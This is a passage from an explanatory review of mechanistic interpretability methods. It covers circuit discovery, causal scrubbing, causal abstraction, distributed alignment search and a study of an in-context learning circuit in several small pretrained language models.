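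The policy was not the best search method for any single purpose. To reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on indirect object identification, it kept 1,123 edges, while ACDC needed only 211. The policy's search took 2,528 runs of the model, compared with 11,918 for ACDC, but training the policy had already taken about 600,000. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed a starting set of about 16,000 edges, half the graph. The two-head circuit derived from small models therefore seems to be only a small part of how GPT-2 small performs induction.

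All of these methods return a list or ranking of parts and, like ACDC, leave the interpretation to people. EAP-IG is still in regular use. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. But this criterion can lead to a poor choice, because the misranking that Geng and colleagues found also occurs between circuits of equal size from the same search method.

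A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on the prompts used to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits for several forms of indirect object identification in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences that repeat the first of the two names had a faithfulness of 0.12 on those sentences and −0.25 on sentences that repeat the second. A circuit found on sentences that repeat the second name had a faithfulness of 0.20 when the first name was repeated and −0.12 when the second was. Both circuits did better on sentences that repeat the first name, so a low score on new prompts doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses a different circuit for them.

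### Persistence across training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points over 300 billion training tokens. At each point they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned indirect object identification. After that, individual heads sometimes lost their roles and others took over, even late in training, but the algorithm stayed much the same. It was also similar across model sizes, although larger models had larger circuits. A description of the heads' roles is therefore a better prediction of the circuit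 in another model or a later checkpoint than a list of head numbers, at least for tasks simple enough for small models to learn.

The same type of head can have opposite effects on the score in different models. Copy suppression heads lower the logits of words that already appear in the text and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the score. In Pythia they raise it, because both names are already likely when the heads act, and the heads push down the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

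### The smallest circuit for the task

The three-step sketch does not require 26 heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task with six names and no other words. Each sequence has a start marker, two names, one of those two names again, a second marker and the answer. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". A model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs got every sequence right.

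The fixed template makes this possible. Add the first two names and subtract the third, and the repeated name cancels:

$$(\text{John} + \text{Mary}) - \text{John} = \text{Mary}.$$

One head can add and another can subtract, and neither has to detect a repetition. A single head can't do both, because its OV circuit treats a name the same way wherever it occurs. The one-head model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%.

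The trained two-head model used a variant of this trick. The first head attended to the first two names and wrote something close to their sum. The second attended to the repeated name and the other name, and its output was closest to the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs reinforces the right name and cancels the wrong one. Adhikari inferred these roles from attention patterns and the directions of the heads' outputs, without ablating either head. The training data contained all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model would generalize to new names.

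Even for this tiny task, the solution depends on the architecture. A model with two layers of one head each also solved it, but its second layer relied on the first. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy by 93%.

GPT-2 small could not rely on the positions in one template, because names can occur anywhere in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues patched in the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings. The logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the position signal doesn't depend on a name's absolute position. A circuit that works this way has to find the name's earlier mention, which the one-layer model doesn't need to do.

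Pretraining also rewards good prediction over all text, and doesn't reward solving this task with as few heads as possible. If the model already has induction heads for other purposes, using them as pointers may be easier to learn than a separate mechanism, even if the resulting circuit is larger. Adhikari likewise suggests that the pressure to do many tasks makes pretrained circuits more complex, but the paper's experiments used only one training task. A direct test would add other tasks to the tiny model's training, one at a time, and check whether a larger circuit replaces the two-head one.

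## Testing a complete hypothesis: causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A circuit can be faithful even if its explanation is wrong, because a faithfulness test does not intervene inside the circuit. To test a claim about what the components compute, researchers have to intervene inside the circuit in ways whose effects the claim predicts. Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is right, so the model should perform as well as before. Causal abstraction changes one variable of the proposed algorithm, so the output should change to a specific new value.

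### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's components, a graph of a simpler algorithm, and a list of which component corresponds to which variable. If the hypothesis is right, a component treats two inputs alike whenever its variable has the same value on both. The method makes as many of the permitted swaps as it can in a single run:

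1. Draw a reference input and start at the output.
2. For each component that matters to the current node, draw another input on which the component's variable has the same value. Compute the component's activation on that input by repeating the procedure one level further back.
3. For everything else that feeds the node, use activations from a random input.
4. Run the node on this mixture, and compare the final output with the right answer for the reference input.

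Redwood's example is a model that reads three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is above 3. Under the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two checks, and C is irrelevant. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), whose correct answer is yes. We first replace it with another input whose answer is yes, such as (8, 0, 4). To match it, we then give A an input whose first number is above 3, and B an input whose second number is not.

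| Component | Condition on the new input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | first number above 3 | 4, with the other two numbers drawn at random |
| B | second number 3 or less | 3, with the other two numbers drawn at random |
| C | none | any input |

D should still output yes. But if A actually checks whether the first number is above 4, both checks now fail, D outputs no, and the loss rises. Ablating C would not expose this mistake, because C is irrelevant whichever threshold A uses.

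Researchers repeat the procedure many times, average the loss, and put it on a scale:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

The baseline is the loss when the hypothesis explains nothing, for example when researchers shuffle the correct answers among the inputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged, but it can be negative or exceed 100%.

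### The textbook induction head under causal scrubbing

Redwood applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two of its heads were induction heads. The model's loss was 0.160 on test texts that all ended in tokens after which induction is often useful. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on unrelated texts raised the loss to 0.213, which served as the baseline. A hypothesis about these heads therefore needs to account for a difference of 0.053.

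According to the textbook account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head. The researchers tested these claims separately and then together, and revised the hypothesis four times.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what all first-layer heads pass on, on average, from the current and preceding tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
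| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also runs four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Under the textbook account, the scrubbed loss was about 0.194, much closer to the baseline's loss than to the model's. The account was weakest on queries. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream, and the induction heads evidently use these copies. Allowing three tokens helped because the heads respond more strongly when two consecutive tokens match, as in X A B … X A.

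The four heads in the next revision are the previous-token head and three heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. Running them normally raised the score to 91%, but it also made the hypothesis vaguer, since it no longer described what they do. The last revision restored some of that detail. Every occurrence of a token has the same embedding, so attending to an earlier copy gives nearly the same result as attending to the current token. The researchers treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and the score fell only to 86%. (Redwood's write-up also quotes 89% for its refined hypothesis, but the step-by-step results give 86%.)

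The low first score did not surprise specialists, and some of the researchers behind the 2022 induction study had guessed it roughly right before seeing it. The revisions matter more than the score because each identified a specific input that the textbook account had left out.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

The vaguest hypothesis gets the best score because it permits no swaps. It describes the whole model as a single step from input to output, so the scrubbed model is the original and recovers 100% of the loss. Adding detail permits more swaps and can expose more mistakes. Redwood Research saw this in a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A general claim about the roles of three heads recovered 88% when combined with a detailed account of how two of them work, 84% when combined with a detailed account of the third, and 72% when combined with both. A percentage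 is therefore informative only alongside the number of swaps that the hypothesis allowed. Redwood suggests letting an adversary add whatever detail lowers the score most, which would expose important omissions.

Errors on different tokens can also cancel. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 on one token and 0.9 on another, and scrubbing reverses the two. The average is still 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers all the loss even though the loss on each token has changed. This is most likely when the model itself has a high loss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' token-by-token score prevents this, but Redwood preferred the average because a hypothesis that must match every output has to explain the model's noise as well as its successes.

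Swapping activations can improve a model's performance. If two components always make the same error, with a variance of 1, the sum of their errors has a variance of 4. Drawing the two activations from different inputs makes the errors independent and reduces the variance to 2. A hypothesis that ignores the connection between the errors can therefore look better than one that includes it. Leaving out components that push the output away from the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, inflates the score in a similar way.

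Other limits come from the data. If two features always occur together in the dataset, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. The method also requires an exact match, so it can't swap activations between inputs whose values of a continuous quantity are only approximately equal. Some properties are so specific that only one input in the dataset has them.

A middling score is hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later regretted having felt sure what the percentages meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but a much lower score might mean the explanation was partial but useful, or that it was worthless. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later review, he wrote that the results had led the team to abandon interpretability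 research within months. But another researcher who applied causal scrubbing to the published account of modular addition reported that it held up well, so the test is not impossibly strict.

### Predicting a new output

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis by predicting how the output should change. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in a particular hidden state $H$, and then adds the third number to it.

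For the input [1, 3, 5], the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. The interchange intervention runs the network on [1, 3, 5] but gives $H$ the value it had on [4, 5, 6]. In the algorithm, the corresponding change replaces 4 with 9, so the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. Other hypotheses about $H$ predict other outputs:

| What $H$ holds | Output after the swap |
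|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| the first number | 12 |
| the second number | 11 |
| the third number | 10 |
| all three numbers | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 9 |

Ordinary activation patching would show only that $H$ affects the output, which is true in five of the six cases. Causal scrubbing would replace $H$ with its value from an input that has the same intermediate sum, such as [2, 2, 7], and the output should stay at 9. But the output would also stay at 9 if the network ignored $H$. Causal scrubbing would detect that mistake only when it randomized the rest of the network, whereas the interchange intervention detects it directly.

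Researchers repeat the intervention on many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted output:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[\,\text{network}(b;\ H \leftarrow H_s) = \text{algorithm}(b;\ V \leftarrow V_s)\,\big].$$

Here $b$ is the base input, $s$ is the source input, $V$ is the algorithm's variable, and $H_s$ and $V_s$ are the values of $H$ and $V$ on the source. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low IIA, because it may solve the task differently from the algorithm.

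Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that activation patching, ablation, path patching and causal scrubbing can all be described in this framework. The methods differ mainly in how detailed the proposed algorithm is and which values the experimenter substitutes. For instance, measuring one component's indirect effect corresponds to an algorithm with only an input, one intermediate variable and an output.

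### Learning where a variable is

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries something else. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns which directions to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, the patched activation is

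$$h' = R^T\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_b + m\odot R\,h_s\big],$$

where $R$ is a learned rotation and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that picks out the rotated coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. The original method needs a manual search for the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too, by letting the entries of $m$ vary between zero and one, and applies the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model.

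Suppose two neurons hold 1 and 3 on the base input and 4 and 5 on the source. Swapping either neuron alone gives a total of 7 or 6, instead of the required 9. But we can rotate the axes so that one coordinate is proportional to the neurons' sum and the other to their difference. Swapping only the sum gives 3.5 and 5.5, which add up to 9 and keep the original difference of 2. If a third neuron holds the 5 and the next layer adds all three, the output is 14, as predicted.

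However, this network copies its inputs into three neurons and adds them all in the next step, without computing an intermediate sum. It would pass equally well under the hypothesis that it adds the last two numbers first. We can distinguish it from a network that does compute an intermediate sum by swapping smaller parts of the layer. In the copying network, swapping the first neuron alone always has the effect of changing the first number. No swap could do this consistently if the layer held only the intermediate sum and the third number.

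The original DAS study found a case of this problem. It reported perfect alignments for whether two items are equal and whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog", but further analysis showed that the representation of the word relation could be split into representations of the individual words. The equality representation could not be split this way, so it is much better evidence that the network had computed the relation by that point.

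Patching along a learned direction can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described these interpretability illusions in 2024. In a minimal case, coordinate $u$ is 1 or −1 depending on a feature, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Coordinate $d$ controls the output but is always 0. Suppose we replace the component of a base vector $(u,d) = (-1,0)$ along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with that of a source vector $(1,0)$. The result is $(0,1)$, so $d$ has changed and the output follows the feature. Copying the source's whole vector would have left $d$ at 0 and the output unchanged. Researchers including some of the developers of DAS published counterarguments. Checking whether the full patch has any effect would expose the illusion, at least in this minimal case.

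### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any invertible map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

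- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order.

The three-number example shows why. If every input has its own activation vector, an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table and assign each vector whatever intermediate sum the algorithm needs. After a swap, the map must convert the new combination (intermediate sum 9, third number 5) back into activations. It can return any vector for which the network outputs 14, and one exists by assumption. The perfect score is therefore no evidence of how the network adds, because the map has done the addition.

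In practice, researchers have to learn the map from examples, which could prevent this. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, a small three-layer network had to decide whether two items match if and only if two others do. With linear maps, the variables were harder to find in the last layer, which looks like evidence about where the network uses them. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%.

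Sutter and colleagues also tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the second mention was of the first or the second name. A non-linear map reached near-perfect IIA in randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every checkpoint. A high IIA is thus possible even when the network can't do the task. However, IIA stayed around 50% for an algorithm that copies the whole first item and does the rest in one step. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

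One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as it should if the map is finding something the model learned. But the IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task itself. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, and there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe this assumption. They have no principled rule for balancing a map's simplicity against its accuracy, a problem that researchers also debated for probes without resolving it.

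A more promising reply is to require the map to generalize to new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from limited data will generalize. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the non-linear map on different names, its IIA was low. Its earlier success on new sentences had depended on having seen the names in training. The held-out set should therefore differ from the training set in something the proposed algorithm ignores, such as which names appear. Another useful control is to fit the same map to an untrained network, which shows how much of the score the map can achieve when the network has learned nothing.

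### Comparing intermediate steps

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both judge a hypothesis by the final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that a valid explanation should also match the network's intermediate steps. Its approach requires a translation at each step from activations into the algorithm's symbols, and another from symbols back into activations. It then sets four axioms, each of which must hold on at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs.

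| | Does the internal value match? | Is the output unchanged after replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the algorithm, given the network's own values | component equivalence | component replaceability |
| All steps from the input up to that point | prefix equivalence | prefix replaceability |

The tests of whole prefixes are necessary because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the chain could be wrong on up to half of all inputs. Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the modular addition algorithm resembles the two tests of single steps, but Palumbo and colleagues note that it did not include the two tests of prefixes. Palumbo and colleagues ran all four tests on that model and on a transformer trained to decide whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They interpret the second model as reading the formula clause by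 clause and then trying the possible assignments of true and false. They report that both interpretations satisfy the axioms.

The tests are easy to run, because counting failures on a sample of unlabelled inputs gives a confidence interval for $\varepsilon$. But the translation into symbols is much like a probe, and the four axioms don't limit how complicated it may be. A sufficiently flexible translation could perform the algorithm's computation itself, as in the non-linear representation dilemma, so the argument for restricting the map also applies to the translation.

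### A variable that passes everywhere

An interchange intervention is useful only if a wrong or incomplete account could fail it. For example, in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), one variable of an algorithm passes in every condition, but another variable of the same algorithm does not.

Circuit Condensation retrains a model so that one behaviour runs through fewer connections. Each round removes the connections with the lowest attribution scores, then trains an adapter (a small addition to the weights) to reproduce the original model's output distribution using only the remaining connections. If task accuracy or general language ability falls too far, the procedure undoes the round and tries a smaller cut. Across four behaviours and eight models, the final circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without retraining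 gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

Senthil Kumar tested every subset of connections in 19 circuits that had become small enough, and 11 of them had no smaller subset that was still faithful. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named. A circuit of similar accuracy from the unmodified model needed 61 heads, including 25 of the named ones.

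Senthil Kumar then used interchange interventions to test two variables of Wang and colleagues' algorithm. One was the answer carried by the Name Mover Heads, and the other was the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads about which name to avoid. The table gives IIA on 200 pairs of prompts for each of three training runs.

| What the intervention swaps | Condensed circuit | Circuit from the unmodified model | Whole unmodified model |
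|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers' output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-Inhibition signal | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Same signal, random unnamed heads | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis applied to an unrelated task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Name Movers write directly to the output, so swapping what they write is nearly the same as swapping the answer. Almost any account in which these heads deliver the answer would pass this test, regardless of what happens earlier in the model. The S-Inhibition test is harder to pass because later heads must also respond to the swapped signal as the algorithm specifies. Random heads and an unrelated task both gave near-zero scores, which shows that the intervention alone doesn't produce either result.

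In GPT-2 as OpenAI trained it, the S-Inhibition score is 0.645, meaning the algorithm's prediction about the S-Inhibition signal fails on about a third of the pairs. The condensed circuit's higher score of 0.965 doesn't mean that the algorithm describes GPT-2 better than researchers had thought, because retraining changed the weights and a smaller circuit has fewer other routes by which the original name can reach the output. When Senthil Kumar cut the unmodified model's circuit down to the same number of connections, it fell to chance on the task in two of three runs. In the third, it still worked and its S-Inhibition score was 0.845, so size may explain part of the difference.

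## Predictions tested in pretrained language models

The best-tested circuits come from small models trained on one task, or from GPT-2 small. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) extends the cycle of prediction and testing to three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. All three are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

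The task is to label a sentence given up to 12 labelled examples, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow. Ordinary text doesn't connect "bar" with complaints, so the model has to infer the connection from the prompt.

### A memory inside the prompt

Gao and Gao propose that the model builds a lookup table from the examples and consults it at the final arrow:

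1. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers, the writers, attend from each label back to the sentence before it. They add the sentence's class (complaint or praise) to the residual stream at the label.
2. The residual stream at each label now holds both a class and a label. Gao and Gao call this a slot, with the class as its key and the label as its value.
3. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
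4. About 90 heads in the upper layers, the readers, attend from the arrow to the slots with the matching class and copy their labels.
5. Later heads and MLPs turn what the readers copied into logits.

A reader works like an induction head that looks for a matching class instead of a matching token.

Two further mechanisms, a gate and a set of brakes, control the lookup. The gate is a signal that some label in the prompt has occurred more than once. Without it, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and favour no label. The brakes are about two dozen heads that write against the most recent label, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent slots.

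### Separating the key from the value

To test the division into keys and values, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that match token for token except for one change. The change was either swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout, which alters every value but no key, or replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, which alters a key but no value. They then patched only the keys or only the values that eight of the readers take from the label tokens.

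The table gives the change in Qwen's margin, which equals the logit difference when each label is a single token. A margin of 2 nats means the model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

| Patched from the changed prompt | Labels exchanged | One sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Eight readers' keys | +0.56 | −0.55 |
| Eight readers' values | −2.16 | +0.10 |
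| Everything | −7.18 | −2.87 |

As predicted, the labels act through the values and the sentence through the keys. Eight readers account for only part of each effect, but patching the values for all heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the effect depends on the sentence's class and not on its wording.

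Gao and Gao also patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, which reproduced the label exchange exactly. This patch would do so in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. After the patch, every other position receives exactly the inputs it would have had in the changed prompt. Gao and Gao credit a reviewer with pointing this out and treat the result only as a check that their code works.

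Gao and Gao also wrote keys by hand for features that the models never learned to label words by, such as whether the number of letters is odd or even. They could not find these features in the activations at the arrow. Adding a class signal to both the slots and the query raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Adding it to only one had almost no effect, which fits a mechanism that compares the two.

Gao and Gao chose each group of heads using one set of prompts and tested it on another, with a matched control for every test. Ablating 20 readers in Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Ablating 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

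To test whether the answer passes through the readers, they changed the class of an example and patched only the 20 readers' outputs at the final arrow. This produced about 60% of the whole effect in Qwen, about half in Llama, and all of it in SmolLM3.

### How the gate works

With one example per class, Qwen gives the right label only about 20% of the time. With two per class it is right 60% to 80% of the time, and with six, 96%. Gao and Gao explain the jump with the arithmetic of the softmax. If $n$ of the $N$ slots match the query's class, the share of a reader's attention that goes to them is

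$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + c}.$$

Here $e^L$ is the weight of a matching slot relative to a non-matching one, and $c$ is the combined weight of the first token and all other positions. Suppose $e^L$ is 20 and $c$ is 40 (invented numbers). With 12 examples, six of which match, the matching slots get 120/166, or 72% of the attention. If $c$ rises to 1,000, they get 11%. The gate can therefore increase attention to the matching slots just by lowering the weight of the first token, without changing how well the slots match.

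Gao and Gao identified the gate as a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with repeated labels from otherwise identical prompts without them. In three strong readers, adding this direction at the arrow lowered the first token's score relative to the matching slots by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, reducing its relative weight by a factor of 6 to 38. Random directions of the same size changed the score by at most 0.2 nats. The gate also sharpened the match slightly.

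The connections on either side of the gate are less certain. Sixteen early heads detect repeated labels, and ablating them in Qwen lowered the gate signal from 18.3 to −0.3. Prompts without repeats have a signal of about −21, so these heads account for only about half the difference between prompts with and without repeats. In a later experiment on new prompts, the same ablation lowered the signal only to 13. On the output side, removing the gate direction from the 20 readers' queries undid only a quarter to a third of its effect on the margin. Removing a random direction undid none, so the queries do carry part of the effect, but Gao and Gao did not identify how the rest reaches the margin.

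### What the architecture forces and what training decides

Some parts of this account follow from the transformer architecture. Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so a reader head with nothing to read must still attend somewhere. If a model stores the class at a label token, later heads can match against it only through that token's key. Gao and Gao expect to find these parts in any transformer that does the task, and they would count a fourth model that lacked them as a refutation. Training determines which heads fill each role, how many there are, which layers they occupy and how strong the gate is.

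Predictions about forced parts of a circuit are likely to hold, but confirming them is weak evidence, since attention in an untrained model also has to go somewhere. However, the architecture doesn't force a model to store the class at the label, because the model could, for example, combine the two at the line break that follows. So finding the key stored at the label in all three models is better evidence than the word "forced" suggests.

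For the parts that training decides, Gao and Gao counted a result as replicated if the effect had the same sign in another model, its confidence interval excluded zero, and the control showed no effect. By this standard, most of the account holds in all three models, though effect sizes differ by up to a factor of three. In Qwen, two heads carry 40% of the information about the new sentence's class, while in the other models it is spread over many heads. Llama's gate is weak, and the model still outputs a label for 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

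One connection's effect on behaviour did not replicate across models. Ablating the heads that detect repeats moved the gate signal in the predicted direction in every model, but in SmolLM3 it raised the margin by 0.90 nats. Gao and Gao think these heads also carry other information. They consider the link from repeated labels to the gate signal established in all three models, but its effect on the answer established only in Qwen.

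### How much of the behaviour the circuit keeps

Gao and Gao tested whether the circuit is sufficient by resample-ablating all the heads outside it at the final arrow, leaving the circuit's heads and the late MLPs intact. Everything before the arrow ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the slots but not how it fills them. They started with 67 heads and added 12 after screening the rest one by one. A later study of meaningful labels added 110 more. The table gives Qwen's margin in nats.

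| Heads kept at the arrow | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 in the enlarged circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarize the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin. These figures give 59% for rare-word labels and 49% for symbols. The random set shows that the number of heads alone doesn't explain the result.

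The enlarged circuit has a margin more than twice the model's, because many of the heads it leaves out reduce the margin. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete because ablating the remaining heads in the upper layers no longer lowers the margin. This shows that the circuit has enough heads to produce the answer, but it is a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion.

The first version of this test had a serious error. The dataset stored each prompt twice in a row with different labels, and the ablation took its replacement values from the next prompt. That prompt often had the same sentences in the same classes, so the "ablated" heads still received useful information. The 79-head circuit appeared to exceed the model's margin by 0.49 nats on symbol labels. With properly matched prompts, it fell short by 0.28. (Other studies are also sensitive to the choice of replacement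 values.)

Ablating any single head in Qwen has an effect of at most 0.14 nats, so the circuit isn't minimal in the strict sense that every head is necessary. Gao and Gao did not test whether it meets Wang and colleagues' weaker criterion, which allows for redundant heads.

The small output of each head only partly explains why there are so many readers. No head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven. If this were the only reason, amplifying a few readers should make up for removing the rest. Gao and Gao ablated 17 of the 20 readers, which lowered the margin on rare-word labels by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced this drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying them by eight made it worse. The 17 readers must therefore carry information that the other three lack.

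### When the labels have meanings

The 110 extra heads came from prompts whose labels were ordinary words, such as "animal" and "food". Here the model can follow either the examples or the meanings of the words. Gao and Gao separated these influences by giving each prompt twice, once with the natural labels and once with them exchanged. If the margins are $M_1$ and $M_2$, then

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_1 + M_2), \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_1 - M_2),$$

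where $R$ is the part that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the words' meanings. In Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35, so $R$ is about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5. The original set of heads kept only about a quarter of $R$. The 189-head circuit kept nearly all of it, which suggests that the model uses more readers when the label is a familiar word.

This gives a mechanism for the earlier finding that small models follow the meaning of an exchanged label while large ones follow the examples. Across four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the margin on exchanged labels rose from −0.03 to +1.05 nats. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate in all four models, but their strength changed. In particular, the brakes' suppression of the influence of word meaning rose from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. This is a correlation over four models, but it is a good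 reason not to assume that a new ability requires a new circuit.

### Predictions that failed

Gao and Gao report several failed predictions along with their successes.

| Prediction | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The softmax formula, fitted on 12 examples, predicts attention on 18 with a median error below 0.07 | 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama | They limited the formula to one prompt length |
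| Ablating the seven late heads that write most to the answer removes 0.3 to 0.5 nats | 0.16, with an interval that includes zero | They count this as weak support |
| Fine-tuning on many examples strengthens the brakes | The brakes did not change, and the readers became about three times as important | The origin of the brakes remains open |
| At most ten more heads in the last eight layers matter for word labels | 37 did | They enlarged the circuit and tied the brakes to word meaning |
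| The early heads that matter for rare-word labels attend to the slots | They attended mostly to the arrows or the new sentence | They dropped the hypothesis |
| The brakes' total effect grows with model size | It rose to 3.8 nats at 4 billion parameters, then fell to 3.3 at 8 billion | Only the brakes' effect on word meaning grew at every size |
| Instruction tuning raises $P$ but not $R$ | Both rose about 2.5 times | They now describe tuning as strengthening the existing circuit |

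The failure on longer prompts is the most informative. With the invented numbers above, going from 12 examples to 18 should raise the share of attention on matching slots from 72% to 79%. In the real models, the share barely changed. One reader gave 18% of its attention to six matching slots and 19% to nine. Each head seems to split a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching slots, however many there are, and Gao and Gao can't explain why.

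The formula had earlier come within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because the fit used two effective constants per head to match four measurements, and an error within 0.1 is easy to achieve for heads that give the slots only a few hundredths of their attention. The constants did carry over to prompts with one example per class, with median errors of 0.07 and 0.04.

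Gao and Gao say they wrote down their predictions for the experiments on word labels, model size and instruction tuning before collecting the data. But the appendix they cite for this lists only results, so readers can't check the original wording.

### Building the circuit and training it

Gao and Gao also set the weights of a three-layer attention-only transformer by hand to implement the circuit, and the model reproduced the gate. On prompts with repeated labels, its margin was 0.83 nats. Ablating the part that detects repeats lowered the margin to 0.39, and adding the gate signal by hand restored it to 0.84. This proves that these parts can implement the gate together, but not that training would produce them.

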